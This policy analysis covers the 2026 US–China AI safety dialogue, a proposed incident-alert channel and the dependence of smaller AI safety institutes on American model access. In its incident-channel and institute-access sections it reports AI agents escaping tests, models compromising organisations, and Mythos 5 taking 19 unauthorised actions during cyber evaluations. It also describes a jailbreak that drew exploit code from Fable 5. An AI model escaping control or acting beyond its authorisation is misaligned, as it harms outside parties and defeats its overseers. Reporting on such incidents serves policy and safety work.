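In mid-November, days before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. The United States already banned sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres elsewhere that used those chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes two main changes. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify the end users. Exporters must also meet additional licensing requirements to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

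The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore tightening controls on China while he led the AI talks with Beijing. American officials evidently saw no contradiction, but the overlap is likely to strengthen China's suspicion that safety proposals are a form of containment.

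Two events could have pressured the administration to act quickly, so the timing may not have been a signal to Xi, although it looks like one. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

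China went ahead with the meeting, and Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader.

### What Bessent said about military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

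An air-defence system that chooses for itself which incoming missile to shoot down is making a military decision, but it is not launching a major operation. The broad version might rule out such a system, depending on what counts as involvement, while the narrow version would allow it.

Even the narrow version goes further than the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the words agreed in Lima. Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither an agreement on military decisions nor the incident channel. Xi may have agreed in general terms to something that Bessent then described more precisely. Until China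 confirms the commitment, other governments have little reason to treat it as more than an American account of a conversation.

Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement, because requiring a human to be involved had nothing to do with who led in AI. In the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He added that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, would remain the most advanced one China could buy.

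Trump opposed restrictions on AI at the APEC summit in China. He told leaders there that the technology was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish news agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation. If Anadolu is right, Trump was objecting mainly to international rules, as he had at the United Nations in September, rather than to all strict regulation. In either case, a binding limit on frontier models looks unlikely, though an exchange of warnings still looks plausible.

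It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the exchange promised for November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and two days before it, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issues are the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

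### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company discovers that its AI agents have escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion and trace it to the United States. Without a warning, they could easily take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation and help the engineers stop the agents before the power fails.

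The message can only do any good if the American company first tells its own government, which can take time. The German Marshall Fund notes that Anthropic found out only later that its models had compromised three organisations in July. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points to the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan.

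American officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, which requires a threshold. If the threshold is too low, reports of trivial bugs will fill the channel and the recipients will stop paying attention, but if it is too high, the warning will come after the damage. The threshold could depend on what happened, such as a model gaining access to critical infrastructure abroad, or on how confident the developer is that it can stop the model. Officials in both countries would need to interpret it the same way.

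The message also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a shared way to classify incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early. He argued that such a system requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that more is needed, because leaders' support will produce only a channel unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

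The Chinese recipient must be able to tell that the message is genuine. AI makes this harder, since a criminal could imitate an official's voice or use the fear of a runaway model to persuade an electricity company to shut down its own systems. Encryption can prove that a message came from the right office but not that its contents are true, so an American government carrying out a deliberate attack could still claim that it was an accident.

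Finally, both sides need a reason to use the channel. The recipient has an obvious one, because the warning may help it protect itself. The sender has a weaker one, because the warning is embarrassing and China might publicise it. Fear of retaliation may be enough to make the sender warn China if China is likely to trace the intrusion anyway, but perhaps not if the agents left few traces.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose making the channel part of a standing forum. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up procedures for alerts, and review incidents afterwards. Regular use would also reveal errors in contact lists before an emergency.

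Very little about the channel is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing. They may have settled more in private, and some details, such as the encryption, should stay private. But the reporting threshold should be public, because companies cannot report incidents reliably without knowing which ones qualify.

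### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the U.S.–China channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The Washington–Moscow hotline actually carried written messages between a pair of teleprinters connected by cable, not telephone calls.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, which began operating that August. Its designers chose written messages because a leader could study a text and have it translated carefully, whereas a phone call is more likely to cause misunderstandings and hasty answers.

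Each country supplied the encryption keys for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. Neither had to reveal its more secret encryption methods. Operators sent test messages every hour, so both sides would quickly discover any fault.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent planes towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. An alert about an escaped AI agent would similarly explain an event that the other side might otherwise take for an attack.

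| What the channel needs | Washington–Moscow hotline | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for messages | Left to the leaders in 1963; a 1971 agreement covered unexplained nuclear incidents | Not public |
| Named staff | Permanent operators at both ends | Not public |
| Proof that messages are genuine | Keys delivered through embassies | Not public |
| A reason to answer | Fear of nuclear war by accident | Early warning of damage, if the recipient believes it |

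The history of the nuclear hotline gives some reason for patience. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, but did not agree until 1971 to warn each other about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel could likewise begin as a working connection, with a threshold for warnings added later. But American and Chinese officials have not yet publicly agreed on what an AI emergency would be, whereas both sides in 1963 understood what a nuclear emergency was.

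### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had crisis lines since 1998, when they set up a direct line between their presidents. A year later, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for nearly a week. In 2001 American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan.

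A military telephone link followed in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who then coordinated Asia policy at the White House, said that calls on such hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

Chinese officials may leave calls on crisis lines unanswered because they cannot speak until the leadership has decided what to say. They may also object to the lines in principle, because a reliable one could make it safer for the American military to operate close to China's coast. Having to wait for the leadership would affect any channel, including one for AI. The objection in principle is less relevant to AI accidents, since being able to report one gives an American company little extra freedom to act.

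The military hotlines between the two countries have sometimes worked. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, learned that China feared an attack and called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, who took the call. Milley had information that China urgently wanted, whereas Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin mostly wanted an explanation from China in 2023.

An AI alert would usually resemble Milley's call, because it would tell the recipient something useful. A written system would make the alert even more likely to get through, since the message would arrive even if no Chinese official was ready to talk. Requests for information would be harder. If a Chinese model attacked an American hospital and Washington asked what had happened, Beijing might not respond, as in 2023.

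Godek and Elmgren's main precedent is a set of regular talks between the two militaries on safety at sea and in the air. The talks began in 1998, cover a narrow subject and have lasted through many disputes. But even a well-designed forum can become unavailable. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 over Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, 20 months later.

### Whether the talks depend on the truce

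The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that talks on AI safety can advance while competition intensifies, much as supporters of limited cooperation predict. The New York dialogue took place less than two weeks after Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead days after the new chip rule. According to The Straits Times, Bessent presented the dialogue in a November speech as a way to guard against shared risks while the countries continued to compete.

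The other reading is that the AI talks came out of the trade truce and would end with it. No official AI talks took place in 2025, when tariffs were at their highest. The 2026 dialogue began inside a trade negotiation, led by economic officials, and the incident channel came in the same package as the tariff cuts. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts fear the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could test the détente.

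The events of 2026 don't settle which reading is right, because competition intensified only in technology. Tariffs were stable, the leaders were meeting often, and there was no military crisis. The dialogue has continued despite distillation accusations and chip controls, so rivalry over AI doesn't make safety talks impossible. But both readings predict that the Shenzhen meeting would go ahead, since the truce was still in force.

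The Geneva meeting is somewhat better evidence that the talks can continue through a trade dispute, because it took place on the day of a large tariff increase. But that increase covered far less trade than the 2025 tariffs, and no second meeting has followed, so the evidence is still weak. For now, the second reading seems more likely for the dialogue, which needs officials to keep meeting. The channel might last longer, because keeping it open requires no concession and each government would regret not having it in an emergency.

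The clearest test would come if the truce lapsed in January 2027 and tariffs rose again. If officials still met on AI, or kept exchanging test messages, that would strongly support the first reading. If China suspended the talks and cited tariffs as the reason, that would strongly support the second. If China cited the chip rule instead, that would suggest that competition over AI had damaged the talks after all, with some delay.

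If the leaders renew the truce, it will remain unclear whether the AI talks can survive a trade dispute, but how the talks are organised will give some clues. A dialogue with its own officials, budget and timetable would be easier to continue during a dispute than one that depends on Bessent and He. Publishing a threshold for alerts would also show that the governments had done more technical work than a summit announcement requires.

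A dispute over Taiwan could end the talks, as such disputes have interrupted other talks. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on the island to avoid major disruptions to relations.

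## What smaller safety institutes depend on

Singapore, Kenya and most other members of the Network have no part in the talks between the United States and China, but tension between the two countries can still affect them. They learn about unreleased frontier models mainly from American companies and Britain's institute, and a US government decision can cut off that information even when the United States has no dispute with them.

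### Sensitivity and vulnerability

How much such a cut matters depends on what the institute can do about it. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity, the immediate harm when a partner changes policy, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after adapting. In its example, two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise hurts both equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic oil at a moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

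A safety institute is sensitive to a loss if its work suffers quickly, and vulnerable if it cannot easily replace what it lost. If a cloud company closed the account Canada's institute used to run its tests, work would stop that day, but the institute could probably rent computers elsewhere within weeks. An institute can also be vulnerable without being very sensitive. If Britain stopped sharing its newest test methods, nobody would notice much in the first month, but a year later the smaller institutes might be using tests that no longer gave useful results.

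Keohane and Nye argued that the less vulnerable partner in a relationship has power over the other. The United States gets some benefit from foreign testers. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Britain's institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before release. But American companies could get much of this help from American testers, whereas Britain can get unreleased American models only from those companies.

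### What the larger partners supply

The times in this table are estimates, based partly on the events of 2026.

| What a smaller institute gets | Main suppliers | How quickly it could stop | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | American companies, if Washington allows it | Within hours | Nothing equivalent; published models are some months behind |
| Test methods and software | Britain's institute, NIST, the Network | At once for new work; published copies remain | Its own tests and other open software |
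| Computing power | Mostly American cloud companies and chipmakers | Days for a cloud account; owned machines keep working | Another provider, or a university or national computer |
| Trained staff | Universities, AI companies, exchanges with larger institutes | Months | Local training, over several years |
| Early warnings | The British and American governments, AI companies | At once, perhaps without notice | Published evaluations, which arrive later |
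| Standing at home | Ministers who value its foreign contacts | By the next budget | Work that domestic agencies need |

Dealing with several American companies helps protect an institute's access if one company becomes reluctant, but not if the US government restricts them all. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

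A legal right to test models has the same limit. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the European Union's AI Office has powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. Britain's institute has no such powers. Yet companies are wary of the AI Office because it regulates them, and a European law would not release an American company from an American export order.

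Testing an AI model takes far less computing power than training one. Five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's supply for AI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but a national institute can still buy enough chips to test a very large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and a few more would provide working space.

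Smaller institutes depend on skilled staff, who are hard to replace. Britain's institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which CEPA thinks helped it win the companies' trust. Smaller institutes have fewer such people nearby to recruit. If an exchange with Britain ended, staff who had already been there would keep what they had learned, so the expertise would be lost only gradually.

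Smaller institutes depend on secrecy rules as well as goodwill for early warnings. Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with Britain, the United States and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya do not, so a classified warning may reach them late or with less detail.

A good reputation at home is the least visible of these supports. A finance ministry that hears its institute helped test a famous model has a reason to keep funding the institute. If the institute loses access to such models, it may lose funding a year later for what looks like a purely domestic reason.

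### Six institutes compared

The figures below come mostly from the institutes' early announcements, and some cover more than model testing. All six institutes are small compared with Britain's. Canada's C$50 million over five years, for example, averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's current annual budget.

| Country | Home and legal basis | Announced size | Ties with AI companies |
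|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A university centre that the government designated in 2024; no statute of its own | S$50 million for the wider centre, from 2022 | Anthropic, Meta and others supplied models for a testing contest in 2024 |
| South Korea | A public research institute; the AI law in force since January 2026 provides for it | About 30 staff planned for its first full year | A consortium with Korean companies and universities |
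| Japan | A public information technology agency; no statute of its own | About 30 staff in 2025 | A cooperation memorandum with Anthropic (2025) |
| Canada | The industry ministry; no statute of its own | C$50 million over five years | A government memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere, mainly about public services |
| Australia | The industry department; no statute of its own | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | A government memorandum with Anthropic (2026) |
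| Kenya | Government officials; no dedicated institute when it joined the Network | None at that time | None known |

South Korea seems the least vulnerable of the six. Its institute has a basis in law, so a new minister might find it harder to close quietly. Korean companies such as Naver and LG also build their own large models, which the institute could test before release without asking anyone abroad. Canada has a similar advantage with Cohere, on a smaller scale.

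Japan and Australia have closer formal ties with Anthropic, but a memorandum of this kind is a promise to cooperate and can't oblige the company to defy its own government. Kenya would lose least from a sudden withdrawal because it receives least. It already has to judge frontier models from what other people publish, which is what the others fear having to do.

### Who could test Mythos Preview

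Access can also depend on how cautious a company is. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let selected organisations use it to find flaws in their own software through a programme named Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. American agencies and Britain's institute also had access.

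The British testers first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute then ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but not that it could defeat a well-defended one.

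Any government could read this within a week of the announcement. Governments could use it to give general advice to hospitals and businesses nearly as well as if they had the model. It was much less useful to a government with its own question, such as whether Mythos Preview could break the software its banks use, because only someone with access to the model could answer that.

Access widened over the next two months. Anthropic offered the European Union access after talks and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own limited-release model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In early June, Chatham House still described the rest of the world as excluded.

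Geopolitical tension explains little of this. Anthropic feared misuse and chose the partners it thought could repair the most important software. Britain's institute had a record of testing that the others lacked, so it probably got access as much because of its skill as because of the alliance. The episode made the institute more valuable to other governments. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

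### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two more models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber defence partners. The American government and Britain's institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

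Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company of a new licence requirement. A lawyer quoted by SC Media UK contrasted the letter with export controls on semiconductors, which generally set out restrictions in advance so that businesses can plan for them. A legal technology company went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access.

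The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

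Britain asked for an exemption but was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In practice, Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations but not yet to its international partners. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day.

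The order treated Britain and China alike, which suggests a change of policy rather than tension with any one country. RUSI describes it as both securitisation and a display of power over Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If RUSI is right, foreign users suffered partly because of that dispute. Rivalry with China may still have made officials quicker to treat a jailbreak as a national emergency.

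### Whether government testers lost access

It is not publicly known whether testers from Britain or any other foreign government lost access during those 18 days, but they probably did. The order covered "any foreign national", and Anthropic mentioned no exception for government bodies when it said it was removing access for all users. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the ban included cyber defenders from international partners. Britain's request for an exemption also suggests that it had none, though the request concerned British access generally. But Anthropic may give government testers access through a separate arrangement, and neither government has described what happened to that access.

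Any interruption to Britain's access ended within about six weeks. Its AI Security Institute was running Mythos 5 in cyberattack tests from 25 to 28 July, according to dates quoted by Willison (2026). During those tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, and the institute traced 17 of them to Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A smaller institute that gained access to such a model would also need the staff and secure computers to contain it.

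It is unclear whether any of the six smaller institutes had access to Mythos 5. If none did, the directive had little immediate effect on their testing programmes, but their governments still learned how quickly a closed model could become unavailable.

### Britain's longer wait in September

The hold on British testing that autumn lasted 17 days, but it was longer for one model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. News that the US government had reversed its decision came on 11 October, 40 days after the launch.

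At first the trouble seemed limited to Anthropic, because the institute was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials already feared that American developers were becoming protectionist, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The White House request that later became public covered both Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies".

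*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Washington restored Britain's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The two governments still disagreed about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just promised to seek common international safety standards, while President Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves. The restored access is some evidence that allies can keep up practical cooperation during a policy dispute.

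Britain was unusually well placed to recover because it had the best-known institute outside the United States, a close intelligence relationship with Washington and a minister working on the problem. Kenya or Singapore could not count on the same result after the same delay.

### What IIASA lost in the early 1980s

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an older institute, survived the loss of its American government support. Scientific bodies from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it near Vienna in 1972. Its researchers built mathematical models of problems that crossed borders, such as energy supply and pollution.

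The Reagan administration stopped paying for American participation, and the US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership at the end of 1982. Britain's Royal Society left in the same period. US officials distrusted scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union and worried about espionage, but the administration was also cutting research budgets at home. As with CAISI in 2025, it is hard to separate the effects of geopolitical tension from those of a new government's priorities.

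Another American body, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, took over the membership with private money, so American scientists could keep working at IIASA. Some of the institute's most influential research came afterwards. Its acid rain model, RAINS, estimated where sulphur pollution would fall and how countries could reduce the damage most cheaply. European governments used it when negotiating a sulphur agreement in 1994. American government funding returned around the end of the Cold War.

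IIASA was sensitive to the American decision because it lost a major contributor, but it was less vulnerable than it first appeared. Others could supply money and scientists. An AI safety institute could similarly replace a lost grant, since a foundation could pay for its staff or computers. But no foundation could get it access to a model that the US government had forbidden the developer to show.

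Britain's departure from IIASA also shows that one partner may leave soon after another. In AI, the two losses could be more closely connected. The US government might let British testers see a model on condition that they tell no other government what they find. Britain would then have to choose between keeping its own access and helping smaller institutes.

### Singapore without American or British help

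Singapore's institute has led joint tests for the Network, but Singapore is not a member of the Five Eyes. If American companies stopped showing the institute their models before release but still sold them to the public, its testers could buy access on launch day like anyone else. They would lose the chance to get flaws fixed beforehand, and they would have to test the models with safeguards on. If a model refused to plan a cyberattack, they would not know whether it lacked the ability or the safeguards had prevented it.

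A ban like the one in June would be worse, because nobody in Singapore could legally use the model. The institute would no longer have to check whether local banks could use the model safely, but it would still need to know what a criminal with access could do to those banks. It would depend on British and American reports for that information.

Singapore's institute could continue much of its ordinary work. It could test chatbots built by local companies, study how well safeguards work in Malay or Tamil, and examine any model whose weights it had already downloaded. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The local models built on Qwen need testing whatever the US government does. The American licensing rule of November 2026 might make new chips harder to get, but the institute could keep using the machines it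 had.

If Britain stopped helping too, Singapore would lose British advice, any tests Britain had kept private, and the chance to ask about a finding before publication. Singapore's copies of Inspect would still run, and programmers elsewhere could maintain the software because Britain has published its code. Singapore also has its own published testing toolkit, Project Moonshot.

The main damage would come as its tests grew old. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows by a factor of

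2^(t/4.7)

where t is the time in months. A 40-day interruption would let models advance to tasks about 21% longer, which an institute could catch up with. After a year without new tests, the tasks would be nearly six times as long. Tests that had challenged the best models would then be too easy to tell them apart. The problem might come sooner, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the earlier trend.

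Singapore could write harder tests itself, but without an unreleased model to try them on, it would struggle to tell whether they were hard enough. A short break would therefore cause some delay, while a long one would leave Singapore less and less able to judge the newest models for itself.

### How far open models and published tools reduce dependence

This may exaggerate the danger. Once an institute has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, the US government can't cut off its access. Testers can also remove the model's safeguards and examine its internal workings, which they often can't do with a closed model even when the developer cooperates.

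Open-weight models are also getting closer to the frontier. RUSI reports that some now approach the best closed systems on tests of cyberattack skill. The June episode seems to support this, since one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's code was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot. If a Chinese model can reproduce that code, a foreign institute could learn about the danger without Anthropic's help.

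An institute that tested only open models would probably recognise most dangers, but only some months after the leading developers had created them. Anthropic chose the comparison with Kimi K2.7 to show that the reported jailbreak was minor, and it had a commercial interest in doing so. The test involved simple flaws and did not show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos 5 on the hardest attacks. RUSI likewise says that closed models keep an advantage in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit flaws.

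Models on public sale can narrow the gap further. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. If they are right, an institute without access to Mythos Preview could have studied similar abilities in a model it could buy. That would not have helped in June, when the government's order also removed a model already on public sale.

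Pre-deployment access is also less valuable than its prestige suggests. RUSI points out that performance in such tests differs from performance in real use, where the user's skill and other software matter a great deal. An institute that knows how its country's hospitals use AI may prevent more harm by testing those systems after release than by spending a week with an unreleased model.

For most daily work, then, the smaller institutes are less dependent than the events of 2026 made them look. They still depend on others for early knowledge of what the newest closed models can do, and open models reduce that dependence only if their developers keep publishing. Many of those developers are Chinese, so an institute that relied on them would partly exchange one foreign supplier for another. The new supplier would have less power over the institute in one respect, because a Chinese company can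 keep its next model private but cannot take back copies already downloaded.

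## Rival groupings and cooperation among middle powers

Two rival groups are now recruiting governments that would rather not depend on either American or Chinese suppliers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Together they have about 60 members, while the Network has ten. Tension may therefore split cooperation into two camps without reducing its total amount. Whether that helps with safety depends on what each camp's members have agreed to do.

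### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, including the European Union. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean also counts Taiwan and reports criticism that the group is unfocused, non-binding and too centred on the United States. Critics also object that it leaves out Canada, which belongs to the Network and shares intelligence with Washington.

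The declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, is almost entirely about economics. Its signatories want to reduce "coercive dependencies", protect investors from subsidised competition, and keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". They come closest to addressing safety when they recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security and prosperity, but they promise nothing about testing models or reporting accidents.

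In June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement alongside the second Pax Silica summit. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, joint projects on energy and chips, and easier cross-border investment. The full text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, mentions "secure and trusted" AI but not safety or risk.

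Ten governments, six of them members of the Network, signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco in November. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes its purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration is the part of Pax Silica most likely to affect safety work. Its working groups could help protect dangerous models from theft, but they could also produce secrecy rules that make it harder for institutes to exchange results.

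### China's organisation

WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica because it rests on a treaty, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), they included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that had signed by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November, when WAICO had 38 founding members, China became the first to ratify the treaty. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications.

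According to a legal analysis by Magliveras (2026), the treaty gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to everyone, creating a fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrowing the gap between countries with and without it, and addressing its risks together. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Its planned work includes training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and aligning technical standards and rules. It does not include testing for dangerous capabilities, although common standards could eventually cover this.

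WAICO's stated aims give more attention to safety than Pax Silica's do, but this is weak evidence of what either group will do. Several Pax Silica members already test frontier models through their own institutes and had no need to mention this in a document about supply chains. WAICO has yet to begin work, and developing countries may care much more about the technology it offers than about its safety aims.

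Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, so its voting rules matter. Its council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members ratified, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would carry a decision at a meeting of that size if nobody abstained. China could therefore lose a vote in its own organisation. China and the United States build most frontier models, but even a strict WAICO rule on those models would not bind the United States.

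Long-term competition for partners seems to explain the two groups better than a particular crisis or a sudden worsening of relations does. The United States launched Pax Silica weeks after the trade truce in Busan and expanded it a month after Trump visited Beijing. China gathered the WAICO signatures while the two governments were preparing to talk about AI. This timing suggests that the camps will not dissolve just because the two presidents are getting on well.

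### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*, an August 2026 Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes a draft letter in which the State Department told the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose between the camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They said governments could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The officials did not name China, but a US official confirmed that the warning was about China's framework.

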